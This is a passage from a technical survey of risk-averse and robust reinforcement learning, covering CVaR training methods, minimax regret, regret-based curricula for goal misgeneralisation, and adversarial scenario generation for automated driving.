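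### Unlucky episodes and difficult scenarios

EPOpt's stated objective is the mean return over the fraction of scenarios with the lowest expected returns. However, its algorithm ranks individual episodes, which can have low returns because of bad luck as well as difficult scenarios.

Suppose scenario A always returns 4, while B returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A is the worse scenario, with an expected return of 4 against 8. But if the simulator draws both equally often, a tenth of all episodes return 0, all of them from B. Training on the worst 10 per cent therefore optimises for reliability in B and does almost nothing for A, even though A determines the robust value.

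Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wants to prevent. If each zero represents a box dropped on someone's foot, B may well be the more urgent problem, even though the robust value does not account for such accidents.

The algorithm can rank scenarios instead of episodes by running several episodes in each scenario and comparing the means. B looks worse than A 20 per cent of the time after one episode in each, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time after ten. The algorithm then keeps every episode from the worst scenarios, including the successful ones.

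Running ten episodes in each of 240 scenarios takes 2,400 episodes per update. With a budget of 240 episodes, the algorithm can try only 24 scenarios, so the worst tenth consists of two or three. It is also more likely to miss rare problems. If 5 per cent of scenarios cause a failure, a sample of 24 has a 29 per cent chance of including none of them, whereas a sample of 240 almost always includes at least one.

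For the hopper policy trained at ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns within a scenario was nearly the same as the mean, so chance probably had little effect on returns within a scenario. In that case, ranking single episodes is a fairly accurate way to rank scenarios and takes little computation.

### Discarded data and blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two defects of training on the worst episodes. One is that it wastes most of the data. With ε = 0.05 and 400 episodes per update, the policy learns from the worst 20, and the other 380 only help to set the threshold. If the algorithm could sample directly from the worst 5 per cent, the variance of its gradient would be at most a twentieth as large.

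They call the other defect "blindness to success". The standard gradient estimate for the tail average is

(1/(εN)) Σ_i (R_i − q) g_i,

where the sum covers the kept episodes, N is the number of episodes in the batch, R_i is the return of episode i, q is the highest return among the kept episodes, and g_i is the direction that makes the actions of episode i more probable. No kept episode has a return above q, so R_i − q is never positive. The update can discourage the actions of bad episodes, but it never directly encourages those of good ones.

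If all the kept episodes have the same return, R_i − q is zero for each of them and the policy stops learning. Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its returns are all equal. If β is greater than ε, the gradient vanishes, however good the remaining episodes are.

The two-scenario example has such a barrier for every policy. An episode returns 0 if the policy takes action 2 in A or action 1 in B. With equal sampling, this happens with probability 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.5θ = 0.5, whatever the value of θ. Training on the worst 10 per cent of episodes would therefore never change the policy. Keeping more than half of the episodes also fails, because the best policy is then θ = 1, which has a robust value of 0. Selecting a whole scenario avoids the barrier because the batch then includes that scenario's successes as well as its failures.

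To escape from a barrier, training needs a very unusual batch. With 400 episodes, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.25, about 100 episodes have the barrier's return, and a better episode can influence the update only if fewer than 20 do. If that doesn't happen, the policy stays the same and the next batch has the same odds. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one escape in n updates is at most

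n exp(−2N(β − ε)²).

For a million updates in this example, the bound is about 10⁻⁸. Larger batches make an escape even less likely, because the share of barrier episodes varies less between batches. The proof assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. Many optimisers carry over part of earlier updates, but in Greenberg and colleagues' experiments this did not get the policy past the barrier.

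They demonstrated the effect in a small maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each of the first 32 steps. A short path passes a guard post, which is staffed in 20 per cent of episodes. When it is staffed, an agent that passes loses a random number of points, 32 on average. The short path has a better mean return than a longer path around the post, but a worse tail average at ε = 0.05.

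A policy trained on the worst 5 per cent of episodes soon learned to avoid the guard. At one point, up to half of its episodes reached the goal by the long path, but none was ever among the 5 per cent kept for training. After about ten updates, nearly all the kept episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and returned −32, so the gradient was zero. The final policy never reached the goal.

### Sampling risky conditions

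Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has one component for each defect. To counter blindness, it gradually lowers the fraction of episodes kept from 1 to ε over the first 80 per cent of training. All episodes are kept at the start, so no barrier can be wider than the kept fraction, and the policy learns from its successes too. EPOpt's first 100 updates serve a similar purpose, but EPOpt then switches abruptly.

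Against waste, CeSoR uses cross-entropy sampling, which makes difficult conditions more common in training. In the maze, the conditions are the guard's presence and the payment. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw the conditions for 20 per cent of the episodes from the original distribution and for the rest from an adjusted one.
2. Run the episodes and find those with the lowest returns.
3. Refit the adjusted distribution to the conditions in those episodes. If they had a guard more often than usual, the next batch will too.
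4. Update the policy, giving less weight to episodes whose conditions are over-represented. If a condition is three times as common as it should be, its episodes count a third as much.

The episodes from the original distribution help the sampler detect if other conditions become the difficult ones. Once the policy in the maze had learned to take the long path, the guard no longer affected its returns, and the sampler gradually shifted back to the original distribution.

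| Method | Mean return | Tail average, worst 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Worst 5 per cent of episodes | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

Both components were necessary. With the gradual schedule alone, the policy learned the short path, and by the time the kept fraction was small, it no longer tried the long one. With the sampling alone, the policy still didn't learn from its successes. Greenberg and colleagues think the sampler keeps the policy cautious while the kept fraction is still large. But exact weights in step 4 would cancel the over-sampling on average, so the benefit presumably comes from less noisy gradients and from CeSoR's limits on the weights (between 1/5 and 5).

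Greenberg and colleagues tested their method, CeSoR, in a driving simulation where the policy had to follow an erratic car for 30 seconds. The car braked hard in about 4 per cent of episodes, and CeSoR trained the policy for the worst 1 per cent. Its average cost over the worst 1 per cent was 28 per cent lower than the baselines', and it avoided the rare collisions that occurred with the policy trained for average return. Without CeSoR, training only on the worst 1 per cent of episodes gave worse average results in that tail than training for average return did.

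A third test concerned servers for a website whose demand peaked suddenly in roughly one episode out of 72. Training on the worst episodes produced a policy that ran eight servers all the time. CeSoR normally ran five and added more during a peak, so its tail cost was 17 per cent lower and its average cost 33 per cent lower. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the tail cost by 44 per cent and raised the average cost by 7 per cent.

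Cross-entropy sampling requires control over the conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator but often isn't in the real world. The designer must also choose a family of distributions that can represent the difficult conditions. In the server problem, the chosen family could not make episodes with one peak likely without also producing episodes with several peaks.

### Mixture policies

An agent may need to be cautious in only a few states. On an empty road, for example, a careful driver and an average one do much the same. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR*, build this assumption into the policy. In state s, it takes action a with probability

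w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) π_n(a | s),

where π_n is a policy for the best average return, π′ is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is a weight between 0 and 1. All past episodes go into a store from which π_n learns, while π′ and w learn from the worst episodes. This makes use of the data that the standard method discards. It also reduces blindness, because π_n leads the agent to the goal often enough to break up the barrier. Unlike averaged play, the policy mixes the two at every step.

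In a version of the guarded maze, the cautious route differed from the fastest one mainly at the start. After training, w(s) was high near the start and much lower further along, as intended. However, Luo and colleagues gave the method the best average-return policy for this maze in advance. The method is also less suitable when caution requires different behaviour in most states, because π_n then steers the agent towards the wrong actions.

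### Return capping

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses every episode but counts any return above a cap C as C. The policy is trained to maximise the mean of min(R, C), where R is an episode's return. Raising a return further above C does not increase this mean, so the mean rises most when bad episodes improve.

With the right cap, this has the same solution as maximising the tail average. For any policy, the worst fraction ε of episodes contributes at most ε × CVaR_ε to the capped mean, and the others contribute at most C each:

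mean of min(R, C) ≤ ε CVaR_ε + (1 − ε)C.

If C is the ε-quantile of the policy with the best tail average, then none of that policy's worst episodes exceeds the cap and all its others reach it, so the two sides are equal for this policy. No other policy can have a higher capped mean, and any policy that matches it must also have the best tail average. In the earlier example, the policy that always earns 90 has the better tail average at ε = 0.1. With a cap of 90, its capped mean is 90, against 85.5 for the policy that earns 100 or 0.

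The right cap depends on a policy that is not yet known. Mead and colleagues therefore move C towards the ε-quantile of the latest batch after each update, but never let it fall below a fixed minimum. Without this minimum, blindness would recur. If the worst episodes all return −32, the ε-quantile is also −32, and a cap at that value makes every episode count the same. A minimum slightly above the return for doing nothing is enough to make successes count for more than failures.

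Return capping removes all the waste, and it also removes blindness if the minimum is above the barrier. It does not separate luck from scenario difficulty. In the earlier example with scenarios A and B, a cap of 4 would still leave only the unlucky episodes in B below the cap.

The tests by Mead and colleagues include PPO trained on the worst episodes, which was usually a stronger baseline than the standard gradient:

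- In a game of six bets with an 80 per cent chance of winning each, the standard gradient learned to bet almost nothing. Return capping had the best tail average at ε = 0.2.
- In a route-planning problem with random travel times and ε = 0.05, return capping and PPO had similar tail averages in most runs, but two of the eight PPO runs never learned to reach the destination.
- In a harder version of the guarded maze, where every step costs a point, all six runs of return capping found the long path. With PPO, two of six did, one learned the short path and three failed to reach the goal. The standard gradient failed in all six.
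- In a maze with discrete positions, PPO also found the long path reliably, but return capping needed only about half as many steps.

The minimum cap made a large difference in the mazes. Setting it to the theoretically correct value, the ε-quantile of the best policy, often led the policy to take the short path. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap makes the short path attractive before the policy has discovered the long one. With a low cap, both paths earn full credit at first, so the policy is free to explore.

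In a simulated moon landing, landing on the right earned a bonus with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100, so the left side was better at ε = 0.2. A minimum based on a policy that does nothing was too low to give consistent results. Mead and colleagues instead used the tail average of a policy trained for average return, which required first training that policy for about 400,000 steps. With this minimum, return capping learned to land on the left without excessive caution. The mixture method ended up on the right because its two component policies favoured opposite actions in this task.

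### Quantile gradients

The integral that defines the tail average is an average of quantiles, so a policy can also raise it by raising the quantiles below ε. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, do this with a critic that learns from every step of every episode. The critic, v(s, u), predicts the u-quantile of the return from state s. During each episode, the algorithm keeps track of a target:

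1. At the start, draw a level u between 0 and ε. The target is v(s, u).
2. After each step, subtract the reward from the target and divide by γ. The result is the return still needed.
3. Find the lowest level at which the critic predicts at least this much from the new state, and use it as the new u.

Suppose the target is 10, the first reward is 4 and there is no discounting, so the agent needs 6 more. The value u is the quantile level of 6 in the distribution of the remaining return, so it is lower in a good state than in a bad one. An action receives credit if its chance of missing the target is smaller than u, and blame if it is larger.

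Luo and Delage add this gradient to the standard one, initially weighting the two equally. The quantile part removes both defects, because all episodes train the critic and successful actions can receive credit directly. The standard part still discards most of its data. In two of the three tests, the quantile part's weight fell to zero later in training, leaving only standard training on the worst episodes.

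Each test had ten training runs per method and 20 episodes per update. The standard gradient therefore used only two episodes per update in the maze, where ε was 0.1, and four in the other two tests, where ε was 0.2.

| Test | Standard gradient | Return capping | With quantile gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Failed to learn | High returns, but the long path only in some runs | Settled quickly on the long path |
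| Moon landing | Slow | High returns, but often landed on the risky side | Landed almost always on the safe side |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Slow but cautious | High returns, but often entered the risky area | High returns and stayed out of the risky area |

The maze result may understate how well return capping can work, because Luo and Delage fixed its cap at the quantile of the best policy, a setting that had often led to the short path in the mazes of Mead and colleagues. The moon landing is also an easier test than the earlier version. The risky side adds noise but no extra reward on average, so landing on the safe side does not lower the average reward. Mead and colleagues had added the 70-point bonus to avoid this.

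Neither comparison includes CeSoR. Luo and Delage left it out because it needs control over the environment's randomness. Designers who train in a simulator usually have that control, but they still don't know how CeSoR compares with the two newer methods. Luo and Delage have no proof that their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy. The combined method can still have the same convergence guarantees as the standard gradient, because the weight on the quantile part can fall to zero.

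## Impossible scenarios and regret

Worst-case training concentrates on scenarios where the policy earns little reward. A scenario where no policy could earn more may therefore take up nearly all the training, as it can with multiplicative weights.

### How one scenario can stop the learning

Suppose the arm has to push a light box, a heavy box, or one too heavy for its motors. Returns are never negative. The table gives the best return any policy can obtain in each scenario, and the returns of two policies, X and Y.

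| Scenario | Best attainable return | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (light box) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Hard (heavy box) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Impossible (immovable box) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every policy has a robust value of 0, including X, Y and one that never moves the arm. A training loop that always picks the worst scenario will keep picking the impossible one. The return there is 0 whatever the policy does, so the gradient is zero and the parameters never change. Without the impossible scenario, the robust values are 4 for X and 5 for Y, so Y is better under the worst-case objective.

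*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure in a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in random mazes. The adversary kept a collection of the mazes with the lowest returns and trained the policy on them. In most runs, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80 per cent of the collected mazes, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary training mazes. The resulting policies did badly even in easy mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that solvable mazes contributed too, because if the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, its episodes there contain no reward to learn from.

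Designers can filter out impossible scenarios by hand, as the checks in COvolve do. But in a simulator with continuous masses and frictions, nobody knows exactly which values make a scenario impossible. Filtering also leaves in scenarios that are solvable but offer little reward, and these can still dominate training.

### Minimax regret

The regret of a policy in a scenario is the amount by which it falls short of the best attainable return there:

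regret(π, ω) = max over π′ of J(π′, ω) − J(π, ω).

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, selects the policy whose maximum regret across Ω is lowest. Policy X has regrets of 0, 2 and 0 in the three scenarios, and Y has regrets of 4, 1 and 0. The rule favours X because its maximum regret is 2, while Y's is 4. Every policy has zero regret in the impossible scenario, so choosing it does not help an adversary that searches for high regret.

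Minimising the maximum regret is the same as maximising the robust value after subtracting each scenario's best attainable return from all its returns. The earlier results about ties, oscillation and cycling therefore also apply to regret. The subtraction also removes the effect of bonuses that differ between scenarios. In the two-scenario example, regret is 10(1 − θ) in A and 6θ in B. The maximum regret is lowest at θ = 0.625, where both are 3.75. A bonus of 10 for every episode in B raises the policy's return and the best attainable return by the same amount, so the solution stays at 0.625. The same bonus moved the θ with the highest robust value from 0.375 to 1.

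When success and failure are clearly distinct, minimax regret can also guarantee that the policy learns every solvable scenario. Suppose a success returns between 8 and 10, a failure returns 0, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 2. A policy that always fails in a solvable scenario has a regret of at least 8 there, so it cannot have the lowest maximum regret.

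### Estimating regret during training

Michael Dennis and colleagues proved a general version of this guarantee in the 2020 paper that introduced PAIRED. Because the best attainable return is usually unknown, PAIRED uses a second agent's return in its place. It trains three networks together. One generates scenarios, and the other two, the student and the antagonist, try to solve them. The generator's reward is the antagonist's return minus the student's, so it gets no reward for an impossible scenario, where both agents fail.

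On average, the antagonist cannot earn more than the best attainable return, so the difference can overstate the student's regret only by chance, but it can easily understate it. If both agents earn 4 with the heavy box, the estimate is 0, although the true regret is 2. The generator is also hard to train because it lays out a complete maze before the agents start and receives a single reward at the end, which gives little indication of which walls mattered. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), networks of this kind tend to produce too little variety, and methods that collect and replay random scenarios usually do better.

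The best-known of these is prioritised level replay ("level" is this field's word for a scenario). The version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used alternates between two kinds of round:

1. Generate random scenarios, run the policy in them without training it, and estimate its regret in each. Keep the scenarios with the highest estimates in a collection of up to 4,096.
2. Draw scenarios from the collection, favouring those with high estimates. Train the policy on them and update the estimates.

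Replay can only repeat scenarios that the random generator has produced. ACCEL, a method from 2022, adds a third step. It makes small random edits to the scenarios it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. If the generator produces one difficult maze, ACCEL can fill much of the collection with variants of it.

### When a policy learns the wrong goal

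Abdel Sadek and colleagues used these methods to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, a mouse that heads for the corner earns almost as much reward as one that heads for the cheese. The two mice behave differently only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, which we can call revealing mazes.

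Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of the training mazes are revealing. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each revealing maze, so its average return is at most α below the best. If α is no larger than ε, training that only gets within ε of the best average may therefore produce this policy. Minimax regret doesn't depend on how rare the revealing mazes are. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy has zero regret in every maze, and any policy within ε of the lowest maximum regret has regret of at most ε in each one. If the policy can't tell which scenario it is in, this bound rises from ε to ε plus the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve, which is 3.75 in the two-scenario example.

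The experiments used three tasks:

- In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner.
- In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the unintended goal is to reach the dish.
- In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, whereas the revealing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time on keys it doesn't need.

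The share of revealing mazes in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 10, with separate runs at zero and 100 per cent. All the test mazes were revealing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with replay and ACCEL, and measured regret in two ways. The first subtracts the policy's current average return from the highest return achieved in that maze so far. The second uses the exact best return, which an algorithm computes by solving the maze.

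With domain randomisation, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest tasks unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes were revealing. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret learned the intended goal in all three tasks at every share above zero, even at one maze in 100,000. The regret-based methods did better because the adversary chose revealing mazes far more often than they occurred at random.

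In the chest task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. A revealing maze has only three chests, so the mouse rarely earns a high return there by chance. The best recorded return is then too low, so regret is underestimated in the mazes that matter most. ACCEL did well in the same task with exact regret, which suggests that the estimate caused the failure, not the objective.

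At a share of zero, neither replay nor ACCEL could help, because the generator never produced a revealing maze and ACCEL's edits did not move the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese, ACCEL learned the intended goal even at a share of zero. The designer therefore has to make the right kind of variation possible without knowing in advance which mazes are revealing. With some trained policies, the mouse still failed to find the cheese in certain places in the maze.

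The methods received equal numbers of training steps, but estimating regret took extra episodes, which doubled the running time in the two cheese tasks from about 40 minutes to 80. With longer training in the dish task, domain randomisation eventually learned the right goal when one maze in 1,000 was revealing. At lower shares, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The exact thresholds depend on the set-up. The policy received the dish's position through six input channels and the cheese's through one, which made the wrong goal easier to learn. With one channel each, even domain randomisation coped fairly well with rare revealing mazes.

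### Better estimates and learnability

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues identify flaws in the two regret estimates that replay methods use most often. Positive value loss measures how much better an episode went than the critic predicted, and counts every shortfall as zero. It therefore gives high scores to scenarios where the policy does unexpectedly well, whereas hard scenarios usually go worse than expected. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's predictions from the highest return achieved so far, so a scenario needs at least one good episode to score highly. In practice, both estimates give high scores to scenarios that the policy already solves most of the time.

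Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, looks for moments when a promising episode went wrong. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 5 at the start of an episode, 8 halfway through and 2 near the end, with no rewards in between and no discounting. If the environment is deterministic and the critic is right, the agent could repeat its first moves and earn 8 from there, so the best attainable return is at least 8 and the regret at the start is at least 3. The method also compares the peak with the later prediction, here 8 − 2 = 6, and averages such differences over several time spans and all the steps of the episode.

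An overly optimistic critic can give an impossible maze a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any maze that the policy has never solved. This excludes impossible mazes, but also solvable ones until the policy first solves them.

With DEGen, a network generates only the part of the maze that the agent can currently see and adds more as the agent explores, so it doesn't waste computation on corridors the agent never reaches. The generator receives a reward for each new part based on the regret estimated in the steps that follow, which gives it frequent feedback.

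Mead and colleagues trained agents in mazes of 13 by 13 cells and tested them on eight hand-designed mazes. The new estimate improved both replay and ACCEL, and DEGen matched them by the end of training. In a harder version, a locked door blocked the way in every test maze and the agent had to fetch a key first, which few random mazes require. Replay did very poorly with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one, and DEGen did best. Its lead grew when the training mazes measured 17 by 17 or 21 by 21. But DEGen takes about four times as long to train as replay or ACCEL, and the comparison measured training only by the number of updates to the agent's policy. In small mazes, replay with the new estimate may be the better choice.

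The comparison also included sampling for learnability, a 2024 method that does not use regret. If the policy solves a scenario with probability p, the scenario's learnability is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the policy always fails or always succeeds. Training on the highest-scoring scenarios avoids both impossible and mastered ones, and does not require knowing the best attainable return. But estimating p takes many episodes per scenario, since even ten leave a standard error of about 0.16 when p is 0.5. The method did poorly in the mazes with a key. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome alone may contain too little information when a few scenarios demand an extra skill.

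### Objections to minimax regret

Errors in the best attainable return can change which policy the rule selects. If a designer believes the best return with the heavy box is 9 when it is actually 6, X appears to have a maximum regret of 5 and Y one of 4, so the rule selects Y. Any overestimate of more than 2 has this effect. For a short list of known transition tables, the designer can avoid the problem by solving each scenario separately. In a simulator, training a specialist policy for each scenario gives a usable estimate of the best return, but this takes a lot of computation if there are many scenarios.

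Regret can also stay high where nothing more can be learned. In the two-scenario example, the policy can't tell A from B, so its maximum regret never falls below 3.75. Suppose we add a scenario D that the policy can recognise, where it earns 0 and could earn 3. An adversary that looks for the highest regret will never choose D, because D's regret of 3 is less than 3.75, so the policy never learns to earn the 3. Michael Beukman and colleagues named this problem regret stagnation in 2024. Learnability has a similar weakness. If earning a reward counts as success, the policy θ = 0.5 succeeds half the time in both A and B. Both scenarios then have the highest possible learnability score, although further training can raise the success rate in one only by lowering it in the other.

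One reply is to keep minimax regret and add a second criterion to break ties. All policies with a maximum regret of 3.75 are tied, whatever they do in D, so the designer can choose one that also does well there.

A third objection is that a policy with low regret may still be unsafe, because doing nearly as well as possible can still mean doing badly. In the two-scenario example, the policy with the lowest maximum regret guarantees a return of only 2.25, whereas the robust policy guarantees 3.75. Minimising maximum regret therefore lowers the guaranteed return across A and B, but it loses nothing in an impossible scenario, where no policy could guarantee more.

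A designer who needs a minimum return can impose it as a constraint and minimise regret among the policies that satisfy it. Requiring a return of at least 3 in both scenarios limits θ to between 0.3 and 0.5. Within that range, 0.5 gives the lowest maximum regret, which is 5. The constraint must exclude scenarios where no policy can meet it, so the designer again has to know roughly what is attainable.

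### Breaking ties among worst-case policies

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) keeps the robust value as the main objective and adds a rule for choosing among policies that tie for the highest robust value. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. The rule is to choose a best-effort policy from those that tie, and the paper proves that one always exists.

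One example has an impossible scenario at one end of its uncertainty range. An agent starts in state 1, where it earns nothing, and tries to reach state 2, which pays 1 per step. Action 1 succeeds with probability ξ and action 2 with probability 2ξ, where ξ ranges from 0 to 0.5. From state 2, the agent falls back to state 1 half the time. If ξ is 0, the agent never leaves state 1, so every policy has a robust value of 0. For any other ξ, always taking action 2 is best. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it returns about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for action 1. Ordinary worst-case optimisation ranks the two equally, while the best-effort rule selects action 2.

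The rule is weaker than minimax regret when policies have different strengths. X and Y are both undominated because X does better with the light box and Y does better with the heavy one. The rule would exclude only a dominated policy, such as one that earns 5, 4 and 0.

To find a best-effort policy, the algorithm first runs robust value iteration and keeps all the actions tied for best. It then runs value iteration on those actions under the most favourable transition table. If a single policy is best, no other policy can dominate it, because a dominating policy would have to match it in the most favourable case too. If several remain, the algorithm compares how quickly their returns change as the transition probabilities move away from the worst case.

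Abate and colleagues tested this on slippery grids. For each direction, the agent had two actions with the same worst case, one with a fixed probability of slipping and one whose probability might be lower. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, picked the better action in 21 to 90 per cent of states, depending mainly on which action came first in the model. The second run of value iteration raised this to 100 per cent and less than doubled the running time. With a separate implementation on a 900-state grid, comparing rates of change took about 5 per cent longer than robust value iteration alone. The grids have ties in every state by design, so the results do not show how often ties occur in practice. The method also requires a rectangular set. In principle, the same tie-breaking rule could address regret stagnation, but Abate and colleagues apply it only to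 returns.

### Preparing more than one policy

A single policy has to compromise between scenarios. If the designer can identify the scenario just before the episode, for example by weighing the box, preparing a few policies may avoid most of this compromise. With both X and Y available, the arm would use X for the light box and Y for the heavy one, and the maximum regret would fall from 2 to 1.

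Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study how to choose the best set of k policies for a finite list of environments. Their motivating case is a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and learns the true layout on arrival. The team can't rehearse a separate plan for every layout. The objective is

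min over π₁, …, π_k of max over ω of min over i of regret(π_i, ω).

The policies must be deterministic and memoryless. A policy with memory could identify which environment it is in and behave differently in each, so counting policies would mean little.

Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. They start from 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause becomes an environment, and each variable becomes a state in which the policy chooses true or false. The policy earns 1 in an environment if its choices satisfy that clause. A policy with zero regret in every environment therefore exists only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. The best return in each environment is 1, so the problem is hard even when the designer knows all the best returns.

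The KAPS algorithm is exact but can take exponential time. An outer search divides the environments into k groups, and an inner search finds the best policy for each group. Both searches discard options as soon as a bound shows that they can't beat the best solution so far. With one policy and a limit of five minutes, KAPS found the lowest regret of all the methods tested on 11 of 13 problems and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, while an earlier exact method did so on three.

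Adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one on all six types of problem. Two policies were enough to eliminate regret on two of them, power management and a frozen lake with unknown holes. Lutz and colleagues solved a maintenance problem with two policies and up to 100 environments in roughly 100 seconds or less. These results depend on learning the true environment before the first action. If the arm can find out how heavy the box is only by pushing it, a policy with memory works better.

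### Adversarial training for driving

Recorded traffic contains few near-collisions, so researchers create dangerous scenarios for training automated drivers. In closed-loop adversarial training, they do this repeatedly and aim each new scenario at the current policy's weaknesses. A typical method starts from a few seconds of recorded traffic and uses a motion-prediction model to generate several paths for one nearby car. It then selects a path that is plausible and likely to cause a collision, given how the current policy drives. The policy trains on the altered scene, and the next search targets the updated policy.

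Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) made the adversary's aggressiveness adjustable in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They trained one path generator mainly to cause collisions and another mainly to produce realistic paths, then mixed the parameters of the two networks. Mixing parameters often ruins a network, but Nie and colleagues argue that these mixtures remain usable because both networks started from the same pretrained model. During policy training, they gradually increased both the aggressiveness and the number of dangerous scenes so that the policy would retain its ability to drive in normal traffic.

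Even when the other car behaves realistically, the policy may be unable to avoid a crash. A car in the next lane may plausibly swerve into the policy's car and leave it nowhere to go. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scenes harm training. The policy receives a large penalty whatever it does, so the gradient contains no information about which action was better. According to the paper, the policy may become overly cautious, or training may collapse.

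AlignADV changes both the generator and the choice of scenes. It tests whether a scene is solvable by having a rule-based driver attempt it with full knowledge of where the other cars will go. The scene counts as solvable if this driver avoids a crash and completes at least 85 per cent of the route. The method then fine-tunes the generator on pairs of paths from the same scene, making solvable paths more probable and unsolvable ones less so. In the paper's test, the number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before, with the cars still coming within 0.58 seconds of a collision on average.

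A second network predicts the probability p that the current policy will get through a scene. Its inputs include the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which indicate how the policy drives at that point in training. AlignADV updates the predictions every 25,000 steps and draws scenes in proportion to 1 − p. Unlike p(1 − p), this gives the most weight to scenes where the policy always fails, so it would be a poor rule if many scenes were impossible. But 1 − p is exactly the policy's regret if success counts as 1 and all unsolvable scenes have been filtered out.

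Mei and colleagues trained on 382 recorded scenes and tested on 98 others, both as recorded and with an adversarial car.

| Training scenes | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Steps until crashes fell below 16% in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | not within 1 million |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,000 |
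| Solvable scenes, drawn at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 693,000 |
| Solvable scenes, drawn by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,000 |

The full method reached the 16 per cent threshold in 40.6 per cent fewer steps than ordinary adversarial training. Removing unsolvable scenes lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement in normal traffic came from the choice of scenes. Crash rates are still far too high for real roads, and the policy crashed in nearly a third of the adversarial scenes.

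The rule-based driver is also an imperfect test of whether a scene can be solved. It has access to the future, so some scenes that it solves may be impossible for a policy that has to predict what the other car will do. Regret in those scenes would stay high however long the policy trained. The rule-based driver also only brakes for threats from the front or side, speeds up for some threats from behind, and otherwise steers along its planned lane. A scene in which swerving is the only escape therefore counts as unsolvable, so the generator learns to avoid such scenes and the policy gets little practice in them.

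## Reward functions as scenarios

Most of the methods so far keep the reward function fixed and vary the physics, the maze or the traffic. Sometimes the designer knows how the environment behaves but not how to score the policy. A driving policy, for example, has to balance speed against comfort and safety, and nobody may know how much weight each should get. Each scenario is then a candidate reward function. With known dynamics, this version of the problem is much easier to solve exactly.

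### Returns as weighted sums of visits

The visit frequency μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ^t. If r(s, a) is the average reward for that action, the expected return is

J(π, r) = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r(s, a).

For a fixed policy, changing the reward function does not change μ, so the return is linear in the reward. To find the worst of K candidate rewards, we compute μ once and compare K sums. Grand-Clément shows that this linearity removes the need for a rectangular set. But changing the transition probabilities changes how often the policy visits each state, so the return is not linear in them.

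The policy's side of the problem becomes linear too. A table of non-negative numbers μ(s, a) belongs to some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability that an episode starts in s′. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts there plus discounted arrivals. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s gives back the policy's action probabilities.

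For a list of reward functions r₁, …, r_K, the max-min problem is therefore a linear program:

- maximise t
- subject to t ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_i(s, a) for i = 1, …, K
- with μ non-negative and satisfying the equation above for every state.

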